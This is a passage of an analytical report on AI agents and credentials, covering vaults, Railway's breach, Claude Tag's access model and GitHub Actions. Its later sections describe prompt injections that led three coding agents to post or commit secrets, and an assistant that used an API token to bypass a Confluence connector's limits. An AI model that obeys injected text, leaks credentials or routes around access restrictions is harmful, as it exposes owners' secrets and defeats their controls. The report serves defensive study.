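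Kenney and colleagues conclude that a misconfigured connector "fails closed", meaning it stops working instead of exposing anything. One case can't support such a general claim. Here the wrong setting controlled where the key goes in the request. If the address had been wrong instead, the vault might have sent the key to a server that should never have had it.

The search for secrets in the sandbox was limited too, because it relied on known formats and telltale names. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that it could have missed a credential in an unfamiliar format. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of skills by planting mock credentials with unique markers. Corvic's team could also have planted a mock credential by setting up a connector to its own server. It would then have known which string to search for and could have seen what the server received.

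The team did not test several possible leaks. A service can redirect a request to a different address, and the login might be sent with it. An attacker can change which machine a permitted address leads to, or take over the permitted service. The team also did not try to capture refresh tokens or test tools that work through a browser. It did not check how the vault encrypts and stores credentials, how it keeps one customer's secrets separate from another's, which administrators can access them, or how fast it rotates them.

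The experiment used a fixed list of probes, and nobody tried to steer an agent into misusing a connector. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt injection test against the vault.

### What the scores say about a vault

The paper also rates eight threats with and without a vault. Each rating is the threat's likelihood multiplied by its impact, both on a scale from 1 to 5, so the highest possible rating is 25.

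| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A credential goes out to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| A connector permits more than it should | 20 | 15 |
| Someone reuses a copied long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages leak a secret | 16 | 8 |
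| Someone sets up a connector wrongly | 9 | 6 |

These scores are judgments by people who work for the vendor, not measurements, so a fall from 25 to 4 doesn't mean that a vault removes 84% of the risk. The table gives only likelihood multiplied by harm, so a reader can't tell whether the team thought a vault would make a threat less likely or less harmful.

The order of the scores is still mostly reasonable. The score for pasted secrets falls furthest, since a user who can pick a connector doesn't need to paste a key. Some people will paste keys anyway, and the paper separately advises companies to detect and block credentials in chat messages. The score for a connector that permits too much falls only from 20 to 15, because hiding a token doesn't narrow its scope.

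Two of the ratings fit poorly with the rest of the paper. Kenney and colleagues write that over-privileged connectors and prompt injection are the threats that "move least", but the score for prompt injection falls by 13 points, more than half. The two smallest falls are for over-privileged connectors and misconfigured connectors. They also rate misconfiguration as less of a threat with a vault than without one, although one of the two connectors in their experiments was misconfigured.

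A proxy or vault can restrict what an agent does with a credential as well as hide it. *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar*, a guide from the cloud computing company Modal, demonstrates this setup on a small scale. Code in a sandbox doesn't have the real key and can't reach the outside service directly, but it gets an answer through the proxy even when it supplies an invalid key. Modal points out that the code can still use the real key without limit, and suggests having the proxy limit the number of calls or the paths they can reach. A limit on paths could allow the GitHub account lookup and refuse everything else, much like a token with a narrower scope. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a proxy for healthcare agents that restricts how many requests an agent sends, where they go and how large they are.

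### What a name gives away

A reference to a secret still reveals some information about the secret's owner. The name `OPENAI_API_KEY` indicates that the owner has an OpenAI account and that a key for it is probably in use nearby. A reference to a secret in AWS's vault also contains the owner's account number, the region and the secret's name. An agent, or someone steering it, can use a list of such names to work out which services the owner uses and which secrets are worth looking for. If a proxy or connector fills in the value, the list also shows which services will accept the agent's requests.

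*Sandboxes that lie about their secrets*, a post about another sandbox for agents, defends readable placeholders such as `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY` because a person who finds one in a log or an error message can see which secret it stands for. The post acknowledges that such placeholders also reveal which credentials the sandbox has, and relies on blocking traffic to unknown addresses to keep the list private. But an agent can still send data to any permitted address, as Anthropic warns in its own guide. Docker's random placeholders don't solve the problem either, because the variable that holds the placeholder usually has a descriptive name.

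Error messages can reveal more. In the assistant OpenClaw, a proxy replaces a placeholder with the secret only in requests to addresses that the owner has allowed for that secret. If the agent sends the placeholder to any other address, the proxy refuses the request and returns a message with the secret's name and the command that would allow the address. This saves the owner from looking up the command, but a misguided agent can also learn from the message exactly what to ask the owner to approve, or what to run itself if it can.

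Thieves do choose secrets by name. An intruder who broke into Railway in October 2026 searched for variables whose names matched the keys of AI providers, according to database logs described in iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The intruder also favoured customers who had stored many variables.

### Railway's October breach

A vault keeps many secrets in one place, so a single break-in can expose far more than one careless agent could. Kenney and colleagues recognise this in their review of earlier incidents. They cite the June 2024 disclosure by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored. But none of the eight threats in their table is an attack on the vault.

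Railway's customers store API keys, database passwords and other secrets as environment variables, which Railway encrypts and supplies to their applications. Railway's API had let an agent delete PocketOS's database in April, but the October breach was a separate event, and no customer's agent caused it.

According to *Incident Report*, Railway's account of the breach (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the intruder got in at 07:28 UTC on 20 October through a previously unknown flaw in the servers that build customers' applications. The flaw let the intruder read some of the files on one server, including a credential that the build servers used to log in to internal systems.

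Railway intended this credential only for completing builds, but the internal system that scheduled the builds also accepted it. That system kept a history of past builds, including the secrets Railway had passed to them. iTnews reports that this exposed the histories of 353 builds. The credential also gave access to stored copies of code, and the intruder used it to download Railway's own source code.

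In the source code, the intruder found a configuration mistake in the system that deploys Railway's software. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, the mistake let them obtain temporary cloud credentials, which they used to reach a machine that held a credential for decrypting customers' variables. Railway has to be able to decrypt these variables to supply them to applications. The intruder could now decrypt them too, so encryption no longer protected the variables.

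Railway removed the intruder at 09:24 UTC on 21 October, about 26 hours after the break-in. It says the intruder decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026), citing the company's preliminary findings, reports that this is an upper limit because investigators could not identify which values the intruder had recovered. The intruder also took tokens for linked accounts, such as GitHub accounts, belonging to 1,852 users. Railway estimates that the stolen keys led to about US$740,000 of unauthorised AI usage.

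On the day Railway removed the intruder, Cooper (2026) advised all users in *Security Disclosure* to replace every variable they had stored, even users Railway had no reason to think were affected. Cooper also told them that Railway had paused all deployments, so they couldn't release new versions of their applications. Builds were not back for all customers until late the next day. A customer who disabled an old key immediately therefore risked breaking an application that could not yet receive the new one.

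Giving agents names instead of secret values would not have protected these customers, because the intruder took the values from the store. A vault's limits on a credential also don't protect it after a theft. Corvic's vault attached a GitHub token only to requests to GitHub, but the vault enforces that rule, so it doesn't restrict a thief who has copied the token.

Without a vault, secrets tend to be scattered across the machines where agents work. The audit in *Caging the Agents* found credentials in shell startup files, in project folders, and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. A thief would have trouble collecting them all at once, but an agent can easily read the ones on its own machine, and the owner has to find every copy of a secret before rotating it. With a vault, the owner changes the value once and the references stay the same. Running Docker sandboxes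 start using the new value without a restart, although the proxy may cache a value fetched from another vault for up to 55 minutes.

An owner can also have a vault without sharing it with thousands of strangers. Docker normally stores secrets in the keychain of the owner's own computer, so a thief would have to break into each owner's computer separately. The protection is weaker on a Linux server that has no keychain, because Docker saves the secrets in a file there, and any program that can read the file can retrieve them.

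## Tools that are already logged in: a forwarded login and a shared assistant

Corvic's vault hid a GitHub token from the code an agent ran, but the code could still use it. Even without a vault, an agent can use a credential it can't see if one of its tools has already logged in. In February 2026 Gabriel Huang found that his agent could use a login from his code editor, though he had never meant to share that login. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the workplace chat service Slack, uses logins that administrators set up for it, and everyone in a channel can direct it.

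### A login inherited from the editor

In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026), Huang describes running the personal assistant OpenClaw day and night on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer. He had given the assistant a GitHub token for only the repository it was supposed to work on. He also programmed on the Pi himself, using the code editor VS Code on his own computer. The editor connected to the Pi over SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer.

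He tested the agent's access in four steps:

1. While connected through VS Code, he started a research program in tmux, which keeps a terminal session running after the user disconnects. Then he disconnected.
2. He sent OpenClaw a WhatsApp message asking it to restart the program. It did so through the tmux session.
3. He asked it to clone, or copy, an unrelated private repository from the same session. The attempt failed with an authentication error.
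4. He reconnected VS Code to work on something else and repeated the request. This time OpenClaw copied the repository and listed its files, including one named `INTERNAL_ONLY.md`.

Huang reports that the editor's connection was the only difference between the two attempts, which makes the test convincing, although he describes just one machine and one repository.

The login was Huang's own. He had signed in to GitHub in VS Code to use Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. While VS Code was connected to the remote machine, it ran a credential helper there, a program that supplies a login whenever Git needs one. Git contacts the helper through a socket, a special file that programs use to exchange data. Any program running under Huang's account could use this socket, including the tmux session.

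In the failed attempt, Git tried to reach a VS Code socket after the editor had disconnected, so the session had apparently kept the address from when Huang started it. Huang writes that the socket didn't exist at that point, but the error was "connection refused", which normally means the socket file exists but no program is listening on it. When he reconnected, VS Code reused the server process it had left on the machine and the address worked again, which seems to be how the session regained its access.

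### Why the expected setting made no difference

Huang had relied on the line `ForwardAgent no` in his SSH settings, which turns off SSH agent forwarding. An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a program on the user's own computer that holds private keys and signs with them on request. Forwarding lets programs on a remote machine request signatures too. Huang's logs show that forwarding stayed off. But VS Code's helper doesn't use SSH keys. It supplies a login for web addresses, and the private repository's address began with `https`, so the setting didn't block it.

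The narrow token didn't protect him either, because a token's scope limits only the requests made with it, and Git used a different login.

Cloning a repository doesn't put the login's secret value into the model's context. OpenClaw may still have been able to obtain the value, because a credential helper has to give Git the login before Git can use it, and another program might be able to request it too. A forwarded SSH agent would have been safer in this respect, since it returns signatures and never the key. Huang didn't test whether OpenClaw could obtain the value, or whether it could change his repositories as well as copy them.

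The login was available only while the editor was connected, but the copied repository stayed on the disk after it disconnected. OpenClaw also ran all the time, so anyone able to steer it could have made it keep trying until Huang next opened his editor. An owner who checks an agent's access at the wrong moment is falsely reassured, as Huang was in his third step. Huang concludes that owners should ask what an agent can access "right now", because the answer depends on which of their own tools are open.

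He recommends signing out of Copilot on any machine that runs an agent, or keeping the agent on a separate machine. He also suggests opening a new VS Code window with the "Connect to Host" command, but he admits that this isn't a complete fix, and he says in his introduction that the same command restored the access. Running the agent under a separate user account should also work, as long as its terminal sessions use that account too.

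### One assistant for a whole channel

Anthropic released Claude Tag on 23 June 2026, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026). People in a Slack channel mention @Claude to give it a task, and others in the channel can follow the work and add to it. It was still in public beta in December.

Most assistants act as the person using them. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* says this doesn't suit a shared assistant, because several people may be directing it at once, which makes it unclear whose permissions should apply, and because it may keep working long after they have all logged off. An administrator therefore sets up a separate account for Claude in each service. As with Corvic's vault, a proxy adds the credential to outgoing requests, so the agent's sandbox never holds it.

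Administrators group this access into bundles, which are named sets of connectors, code repositories, permitted web addresses, add-ons and instructions. They can apply a bundle to all of Slack, to one workspace (usually a company or a division) or to one channel. Each channel also inherits the bundles applied to its workspace and to all of Slack. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a company has one bundle for reading data, one for changing code and one for monitoring its systems. The platform engineers' channel gets all three, and the sales analysts' channel gets only the bundle for reading data.

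According to Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access*, if two bundles contain credentials for the same service, Claude uses the one from the narrower level, so a channel's credential takes precedence over its workspace's. If the service rejects that credential, Claude doesn't try the other one. Anthropic advises against having two credentials for one service at the same level, because administrators can't control which one Claude will use.

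Repositories follow a different rule. Claude gets every repository from every bundle that applies, so a channel's own bundle can add repositories but can't take any away. Suppose an administrator gives all of Slack broad access and then tries to restrict one channel:

| | Key for the data warehouse | Repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bundle for all of Slack | Read and write | Every repository |
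| Bundle for the channel | Read only | `website` |
| What Claude has in the channel | Read only | Every repository |

The restriction works for the data warehouse but has no effect on the code. Administrators can easily miss this when they read the bundles one at a time, so Pluto Security, which tested Claude Tag in July, advises them to check the combined result for each channel. Pluto saw one connection that covered all of an organisation's repositories. Anthropic says that option also includes repositories created later.

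### Who can direct it

A bundle's access extends to everyone who can ask Claude for something in the channel. In July, Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* said that this included anyone in the connected Slack workspace by default, even people without a Claude account. Companies could restrict access to their own organisation's members or, on the Enterprise plan, to people with certain roles.

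Anthropic warns that a bundle on a public channel gives its access to anyone who joins, and that in most workspaces anyone can join. An owner can also apply a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as `inc-*` for incidents. Claude then joins each new public channel with a matching name and has the bundle's access there. Anyone who can rename a channel can therefore make the bundle apply to it by giving it a matching name.

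The limits have also changed since the security companies wrote about them. In July, Claude didn't work in channels shared with another company. By late November, administrators could turn it on there, and the other company's staff could then use the connectors in any bundle attached directly to the channel.

### A document the asker cannot open

Suppose a company keeps a pricing plan in a Google Drive folder that only the finance team can open. An administrator creates a Drive account for Claude, shares the folder with it, and attaches the login to a channel where finance and marketing are preparing a product launch. Dana, from marketing, is in the channel. When she tries to open the plan in Drive, Drive refuses. Then she asks Claude to summarise it:

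1. Claude requests the document from Drive without supplying a login.
2. The proxy finds that the channel has a credential for Drive and adds it to the request.
3. Drive checks whether Claude's account may read the document. It may, so Drive returns the text.
4. Claude posts a summary in the channel, where Dana can read it.

Both checks worked correctly, but neither covered Dana's permissions. Anthropic intends the product to work this way, and tells users in its documentation that Claude can summarise a document their own account can't open, if the channel's connector can open it.

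Dana did much what the user did who gave Tymshare's compiler the name of the billing file. She named a document, and a program with more authority than hers opened it. But nobody at Tymshare wanted users to overwrite the billing records, while the administrator here may have wanted the whole launch team to see the plan. In that case, Claude has only done its job. If the administrator meant the folder for finance alone and overlooked who else was in the channel, Claude is a confused deputy. The requests are identical in both cases, so the proxy and Drive can't distinguish them.

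Two companies describe this effect in ways that seem to conflict. Tenable, an Anthropic partner, writes that channel invitations "do not confer new permissions on the invitee". Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* calls a Slack invitation "an access grant", and gives the example of a marketer who joins a channel and gets customer numbers from a data warehouse she has never had access to. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, both are right, because the invitation gives the marketer new authority but no new permission. Her own login still wouldn't work on the warehouse, but she can now get its data by asking Claude. A company deciding whom to invite needs to consider the authority each invitee would gain.

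To compare the alternatives, let *A* be everything the channel's account can access and *P* everything Dana's own account can access. Suppose Dana has private notes in Drive that she hasn't shared with Claude's account.

| Whose permissions count | What Claude can reach for Dana | Pricing plan | Dana's notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The channel's account | *A* | Yes | No |
| Dana's account | *P* | No | Yes |
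| Both | *A* ∩ *P* | No | No |

In June, Anthropic announced plans to offer the check in the last row to organisations with complex clearance rules. According to its December documentation, what Claude could do with a channel's access still never depended on who asked.

An administrator can avoid the problem without such a check by giving the channel's account access only to what every member can already open. But a new member may not be able to open all of it, and the account would then give that person extra access without any change to the bundle.

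When Pluto Security asked Claude to summarise a private Slack channel from outside that channel, it declined, even when the person asking was a member. But when Pluto had Claude save a harmless test fact to its memory in one public channel, Claude later repeated the fact to a different user in another. If Claude saved part of the pricing plan in the same way, the information could reach people who weren't in the launch channel.

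### Whose name appears in the record

In a channel, Claude posts as the Claude app and opens pull requests, or proposed code changes, as the Claude GitHub App. Every other service records Claude's actions under the account the administrator connected. Drive's log would show that Claude's account had read the pricing plan, but not that Dana had asked for it. Someone investigating would have to find her request in Slack. Pull requests link back to the Slack thread they came from, but Anthropic says no log lists every action with the name of the person who asked for it.

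Tenable reports that for services such as Google Drive, Claude uses the login of the administrator who connected the service. If that was a personal login, the log would show the administrator's name, and Claude could reach whatever the login covered. Anthropic's *Per-service connection guides* tell administrators always to connect a dedicated account instead. But one option in Anthropic's June instructions was for an administrator to sign in once, after which Claude acted as that account. Tenable's description is therefore accurate when administrators sign in as themselves, which they don't have to do.

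Accounts of Anthropic's own records differ more. In June Anthropic wrote that it recorded every network call made with Claude's credentials. In July Pluto Security had Claude create a GitHub issue and found no entry for it in the log of network requests that administrators can download. According to a note beside the download button, the log left out Git and MCP traffic. By December Anthropic was calling the log "best effort" and warning that a missing entry doesn't prove Claude made no request. Pluto's result fits the December description better than the June claim.

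Pluto overstates the gap when it writes that such actions "leave no trace", since it also tells administrators to look for them in GitHub's log. Companies on the Enterprise plan can also retrieve transcripts that include Claude's tool calls. Anthropic seems to have closed another gap that Pluto found. In July, the details of a scheduled task didn't show who had created it, but by December they did.

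Opening pull requests under Claude's name can also weaken a safeguard. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so a project that requires one approval normally has two people look at each change. If Dana asks Claude for a change, Claude is the author, so she can approve and merge it alone. Anthropic points this out and suggests requiring two approvals, at least for Claude's pull requests.

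### The case for acting as the user

If an agent uses the login of the person who asked, the service applies that person's permissions and records that person's name. Slack's GitHub integration works this way, according to Tenable, which recommends the approach wherever the task allows it. Dana couldn't have read the pricing plan through such an assistant, and no administrator would have had to predict who might join the channel. She could also use it for material that no shared account should have access to, such as her mail.

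The drawback is that the agent can usually do everything the person can. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), written for Okta, a company that sells login services, examined several online MCP servers, all of which gave the agent the same access as the user who had authorised it. With Atlassian's server, an administrator couldn't let agents edit pages in Confluence, the company's documentation platform, without also letting them change tasks in Jira, its task tracker. Anthropic has since given organisations some control over this. An owner can, for example, allow a connector to read but not write, and individual users can't override the setting.

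Huang's agent also acted as its user, but without his approval and on a repository he had tried to exclude. GitHub presumably recorded the copying as his own activity, so its log wouldn't have helped him notice it.

Claude Tag now offers a version of this in channels. In June, people could use connectors from their own Claude accounts, called personal connectors, only in direct messages. Anthropic argued then that without personal credentials, a shared channel could "never become a side door into someone's private documents". By September, a limited number of organisations could also use personal connectors in channels, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*. By December, they were on in channels for every organisation on the Team plan, and Anthropic noted that no setting turned them off there for a whole organisation.

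Claude asks before it first uses someone's connectors for a channel task, and it uses them only for that person's own requests. The user can choose to review every result before it appears in the channel, or only those that an automatic check flags as sensitive. Anthropic warns that the check can miss sensitive results and doesn't consider whether others in the channel have the same access. If Dana's colleague in finance asks Claude about the pricing plan and lets it post the answer, Dana can read it too. People could already paste confidential text into a chat, but here the user may not have seen the text before Claude posts it.

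### The case for a separate account

An agent with its own account can have less access than any of the people who use it. If it only answers questions about sales figures, its login can be limited to reading them, while the staff asking the questions can probably read and change much more. An owner can also withdraw the agent's access in one place, and the services' logs show its actions separately from everyone else's.

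It is also more practical for work that runs unattended. A check that requires both the channel and the user to have permission is hard to apply when no user has just made a request. The administrator would have to decide whose permissions count, perhaps those of the person who scheduled the task. Winterford and colleagues add that tokens people create under their own accounts often stop working when a company removes the account, which also stops the automated work that relies on them.

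Pluto Security set up a daily Claude Tag task by posting one sentence in a channel, and nobody had to approve it. Such a task runs with the channel's access and continues after its creator leaves the organisation, unless someone also removes that person from the channel.

A separate account is safer only if somebody limits its access, and Claude Tag's setup did little to encourage this. Pluto found that the setup screen recommended covering the whole workspace rather than one channel. Anthropic wrote in June that the teams that got the most out of Claude gave it "generous access from the start", although in the same post it also advised starting in a few channels and extending access one step at a time.

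Claude's own account therefore suits material that everyone in the channel is already allowed to see, and work that has to continue when people are away. For confidential documents, it is safer for Claude to act as the user, provided the user checks the answer before the rest of the channel sees it.

### The Confluence workaround

Limits on a connector or a dedicated account don't help if someone gives the agent another way in. In NordLayer's second case, according to TechRadar, the company had connected an AI assistant to its Confluence through MCP, but the connection appeared to block the pages an employee wanted. The employee suggested using an API token instead, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

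TechRadar doesn't report whether the employee could open the pages in a browser. The employee probably could, because a token that someone creates under their own account usually has that person's permissions. If so, the company had restricted the assistant but not the employee, and the token gave the assistant the employee's access. Confluence accepted the token because it was valid. TechRadar writes only that the official connection "appeared" to prevent access, so the connection may instead have been malfunctioning.

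NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says both of the company's cases happened because agents haven't been trained as employees and so don't know a company's rules. This doesn't fit the Confluence case well, because the employee suggested the token. TechRadar says the employee may only have wanted convenience. A clearer rule might have stopped the employee or the agent, but the connector couldn't have stopped either.

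A connector's limits therefore restrict the agent only while it has no broader credential for the same service. The workaround probably also exposed a secret value that the official connection would have kept hidden, since the employee had to give the assistant the token somehow. Such API tokens are typically long-lived, according to Winterford and colleagues.

Claude Tag makes such a substitution harder, at least for GitHub. Anthropic says that Claude's requests still go out as the Claude GitHub App even if an administrator adds a GitHub connector with a different token. This works because all of the assistant's traffic passes through Anthropic's systems. An assistant on an employee's laptop may be able to contact Confluence directly, so the company would have to enforce the limit in Confluence itself, for example by controlling who can create tokens. TechRadar also advises companies to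 provide approved ways to get information, since people are then less likely to work around a restriction.

### Misuse without copying

Neither the model nor the sandbox receives a channel's credentials, so someone who steers Claude can't copy them and use them elsewhere. An administrator can cut off everyone who relies on a bundle by deleting it, although Anthropic said in July that running sessions might keep a credential for a short time.

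Claude can still do anything the credential permits. It could post the pricing plan to the wrong people or make a harmful change in a connected service, either because a channel member asked or by mistake. An outsider might also be able to cause this through prompt injection. Pluto Security put instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and project files, and Claude refused all the harmful ones. Pluto cautions that it tried only a small number and that the model might respond differently another time. Limiting what the credential permits is more dependable than relying on the model to refuse. Under Anthropic's June instructions, an administrator could also set the proxy to allow requests that read data and block those that delete it.

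Hiding a credential doesn't hide other secrets it gives access to. In Oasis Security's example, the marketer could also ask Claude to read the source code of the company's payment page, including API keys that developers had left in it. Those keys would enter Claude's context, and if Claude repeated them in its answer, anyone in the channel could copy them.

Claude may also be able to start other programs that have their own credentials. Pluto Security wrote in July that Claude Tag couldn't make any changes in GitHub Actions. By December, Anthropic's documentation described a narrower restriction, under which Claude could start some jobs and propose changes to the files that define them, but couldn't approve a job that was waiting for a person.

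## Jobs that receive tokens: prompt injection in GitHub Actions

Some AI agents run inside GitHub Actions jobs, on the same machine as the jobs' credentials. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that text written by strangers could make three of these agents leak those credentials. Claude Tag also starts GitHub Actions jobs, but it never receives their credentials.

### From event to finished job

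A job begins with an event, such as a push (new commits sent to a repository), a pull request, or a comment on an issue, which is GitHub's name for a bug report or request. GitHub starts every workflow that lists the event. A job that tests a pull request usually runs like this:

1. GitHub chooses which version of the workflow file to use. The pull request may contain a different version from the default branch, the project's main line of code.
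2. GitHub creates the job's temporary token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which gives access to the repository.
3. The runner downloads the code with an action named `actions/checkout`. Unless the owner turns this off, the action also saves the token on the runner's disk so that later git commands can log in.
4. The runner carries out the remaining steps. It supplies a named secret, such as `DEPLOY_KEY`, only where the workflow refers to it.
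5. The job ends and `GITHUB_TOKEN` stops working, while the named secrets remain valid.

### What a stranger's pull request receives

An outsider can't write to the repository, so they change the code in a fork and open a pull request from there. Two events can start a workflow in response, and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how they differ.

For the `pull_request` event, GitHub runs the workflow file from a trial merge of the pull request into the project. An outsider may have rewritten that file, so GitHub gives the job a read-only token and withholds other secrets. It may also wait for a maintainer's approval before running the job. For `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the file from the default branch, which outsiders can't change, so it gives the job secrets and a token with write access.

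| Event | Who can cause it | Token | Named secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | People with write access | Can write | Yes |
| `pull_request` from a branch of the repository | People with write access | Can write | Yes |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone | Read only | No |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Can write | Yes |
| New issue or comment | Anyone | Can write | Yes |

These are the usual defaults, and a workflow can lower the token's permissions. *Triggers and Privilege* (2026), a git.cynarski.dev guide for people who write workflows, rates the cases in the last two rows as high risk. Administrators of private repositories can also send secrets and write tokens to jobs from forks, according to RunsOn, which sells runners for GitHub Actions.

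Owners often choose `pull_request_target` because their tests need a secret. They then have the job download and run the outsider's code, which gives that code everything the job has received. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and it has led to several supply-chain attacks. On 18 June 2026 GitHub (2026) released a version of `actions/checkout` that blocks its common forms. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that updated older versions did the same by August. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the change doesn't cover jobs that start from an issue comment or jobs that fetch the code with other commands.

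GitHub also planned to block `pull_request_target` from 2 December 2026 in public repositories whose owners had not set their own policy. In late November, GitHub was only recording which jobs the rule would have stopped.

Most of these measures are meant to keep an outsider's code away from the secrets. But an outsider can steer an agent with text alone, such as a pull request title, even if the job runs only trusted code. Any workflow that uses an agent to answer new issues must give the agent text from strangers, and GitHub supplies that job with secrets by default.

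### Inside the job or outside it

An agent that runs as a step in a job shares a machine with the job's credentials and may be able to read them. An agent outside the job, such as one on a developer's laptop or in a service like Claude Tag, can trigger the job or change the files it uses without running on that machine.

Suppose a company publishes its website with a deployment job. The job starts whenever a commit reaches the default branch, `main`. It runs `deploy.sh`, a script from the repository, and gives it `DEPLOY_KEY`, which permits any change to the web server. An agent outside the job can push its own branches and open pull requests, but only a person can merge them into `main`.

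The agent proposes a change to `deploy.sh` to delete old files from the server before each upload. Because of a mistake, or because an outsider has steered the agent, the new script will also delete customers' documents. A developer skims the proposal and merges it. The merge starts the job, the runner gives the new script the key, and the script deletes the documents. The agent had no access to the server and never saw the key, but the job acted as a confused deputy by running the agent's commands with that key.

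The agent may not need the merge if it can edit the workflow file, because it can then make the job run on its own branch. A workflow triggered by a push from someone with write access receives the repository's secrets, so the altered job would get `DEPLOY_KEY` before anyone had reviewed the change. The job could then print the key in an encoded form that log masking misses, and an agent that can read the log could decode it.

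The company can prevent this second route by storing the key in an environment, which is a named deployment target with its own secrets and rules. A rule that allows only `main` would keep the key from jobs on the agent's branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that for a `pull_request` job the rule checks the trial merge, so a proposal to change `main` doesn't count as `main`. But a `pull_request_target` job does, because its workflow file comes from `main`, so the rule offers no protection if that job runs the proposal's code.

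By default, anyone with write access can start workflows. According to GitHub (2026), owners can now let someone contribute code without letting them start workflows, and the rules also cover Copilot and other apps. In the example, such a rule would stop the job on the agent's branch. It wouldn't stop the first route, where a developer who is allowed to start the job does so by merging.

An agent inside one job can also open a pull request that starts another job. RunsOn reports that, since June 2026, `pull_request` jobs wait for approval if a workflow opened the pull request with its `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

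### Three agents that gave away their credentials

Guan published his findings on 15 April 2026 in a post that ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces. He found the problem in an Anthropic product, then tested two other products with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which looks for security flaws in pull requests, put the pull request's title directly into the model's prompt. The agent's process inherited all the job's environment variables, including an Anthropic API key and `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Guan wrote a title that led the agent to list these values and report them as a security finding. The software posted the finding as a comment on the pull request, and the values also appeared in the job's log.

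Google's Gemini CLI Action can answer and sort issues. Its prompt included the issue's title, body and comments, all of which an outsider can write. The project's owner had supplied an API key so that the agent could use Gemini. The agent posted the whole key in a comment on the issue, where anyone could read it.

GitHub Copilot Agent works on issues that people assign to it and opens a pull request with the result. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment in an issue. GitHub passes such comments to the agent but doesn't show them on the page, so the person who assigned the issue would have seen only a harmless request. The agent had access to four credentials: `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a token for Copilot's own service, a one-time value for the job, and a token labelled as a personal access token. It saved them in a file and committed the file to its pull request. GitHub had added several safeguards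 to prevent such theft, but none stopped it.

In the first two cases, the secret values entered the model's context, since the model repeated them in its reply. In the Copilot case, they may not have, because a command wrote them directly to the file, so a filter on the model's input could have missed them.

The three attacks also differ in who could have carried them out. Anyone who can comment on a public issue could have tried the Gemini attack. The Copilot attack required a person to assign the issue to Copilot. Anthropic's sample workflow starts on `pull_request`, so on a public repository, a run triggered from a stranger's fork would receive no API key, and the agent couldn't have called its model. An attacker would have needed write access, or a project whose owner had chosen a riskier setting. Guan acknowledges this default and says some projects use riskier settings.

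One example is the public repository liam-hq/liam, which used Anthropic's action. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the Johns Hopkins group and Guan, lists its workflow among those the researchers could hijack through a pull request. They received a bounty for the report.

### How the vendors responded

Anthropic rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10) and paid Guan $100. It told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It then blocked the one command he had used to list the credentials, and added security advice to its documentation. The instructions for *Claude Code Security Review* now include a warning that the action isn't hardened against prompt injection and that projects should use it only on pull requests they trust.

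That limit is reasonable for a company whose own staff write all the code, but less so for an open-source project, which probably needs a security check most on code from strangers. The warning also seems to date from Guan's report, so people who installed the action earlier may not have seen it.

Google paid $1,337. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports, citing Guan, that Google added more warnings to the model's instructions but did not change the agent's tools. Fendley and colleagues write that Google fixed a flaw of this kind in the same action. Both accounts may be accurate if the new warnings stopped the attack that Fendley and colleagues had demonstrated. But the prompt in their example had already labelled the outsider's text as untrusted, and the attack still worked.

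GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then sent evidence from Copilot's code that the software was supposed to keep these credentials from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. It called the problem a known "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict the access further.

Anthropic's fix was also narrow. Guan points out that other commands can reveal the same information. He told SecurityWeek that the method should still work in principle, although he hadn't tried to get past the new block. He recommends instead that the owner list the few tools an agent needs and that the software refuse all others.

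None of the three companies published a security advisory or requested a CVE number, the public identifier for a software flaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic's sample workflow always uses the latest version of the action, so projects that copied it should have received the block automatically. Security guides often advise pinning a workflow to a specific version instead. Projects pinned to an older version would not have received the block, and their maintainers got no advisory about the need to update.

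### Instructions that arrive with the code

An outsider can also steer an agent through an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or Gemini CLI's `GEMINI.md`. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding such a file to a pull request. The job downloads the proposed code, and the agent software loads the outsider's file before the review begins. The model can't tell that the owner didn't write it.

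The researchers ran real workflows in temporary repositories on GitHub, five times for each attack. Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text of pull requests and issues. Seven of the nine followed both attacks made through an instruction file, including four of the six that had resisted the text attacks. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds. Five runs is a small sample, and the researchers calculated that an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate of up to 43%.

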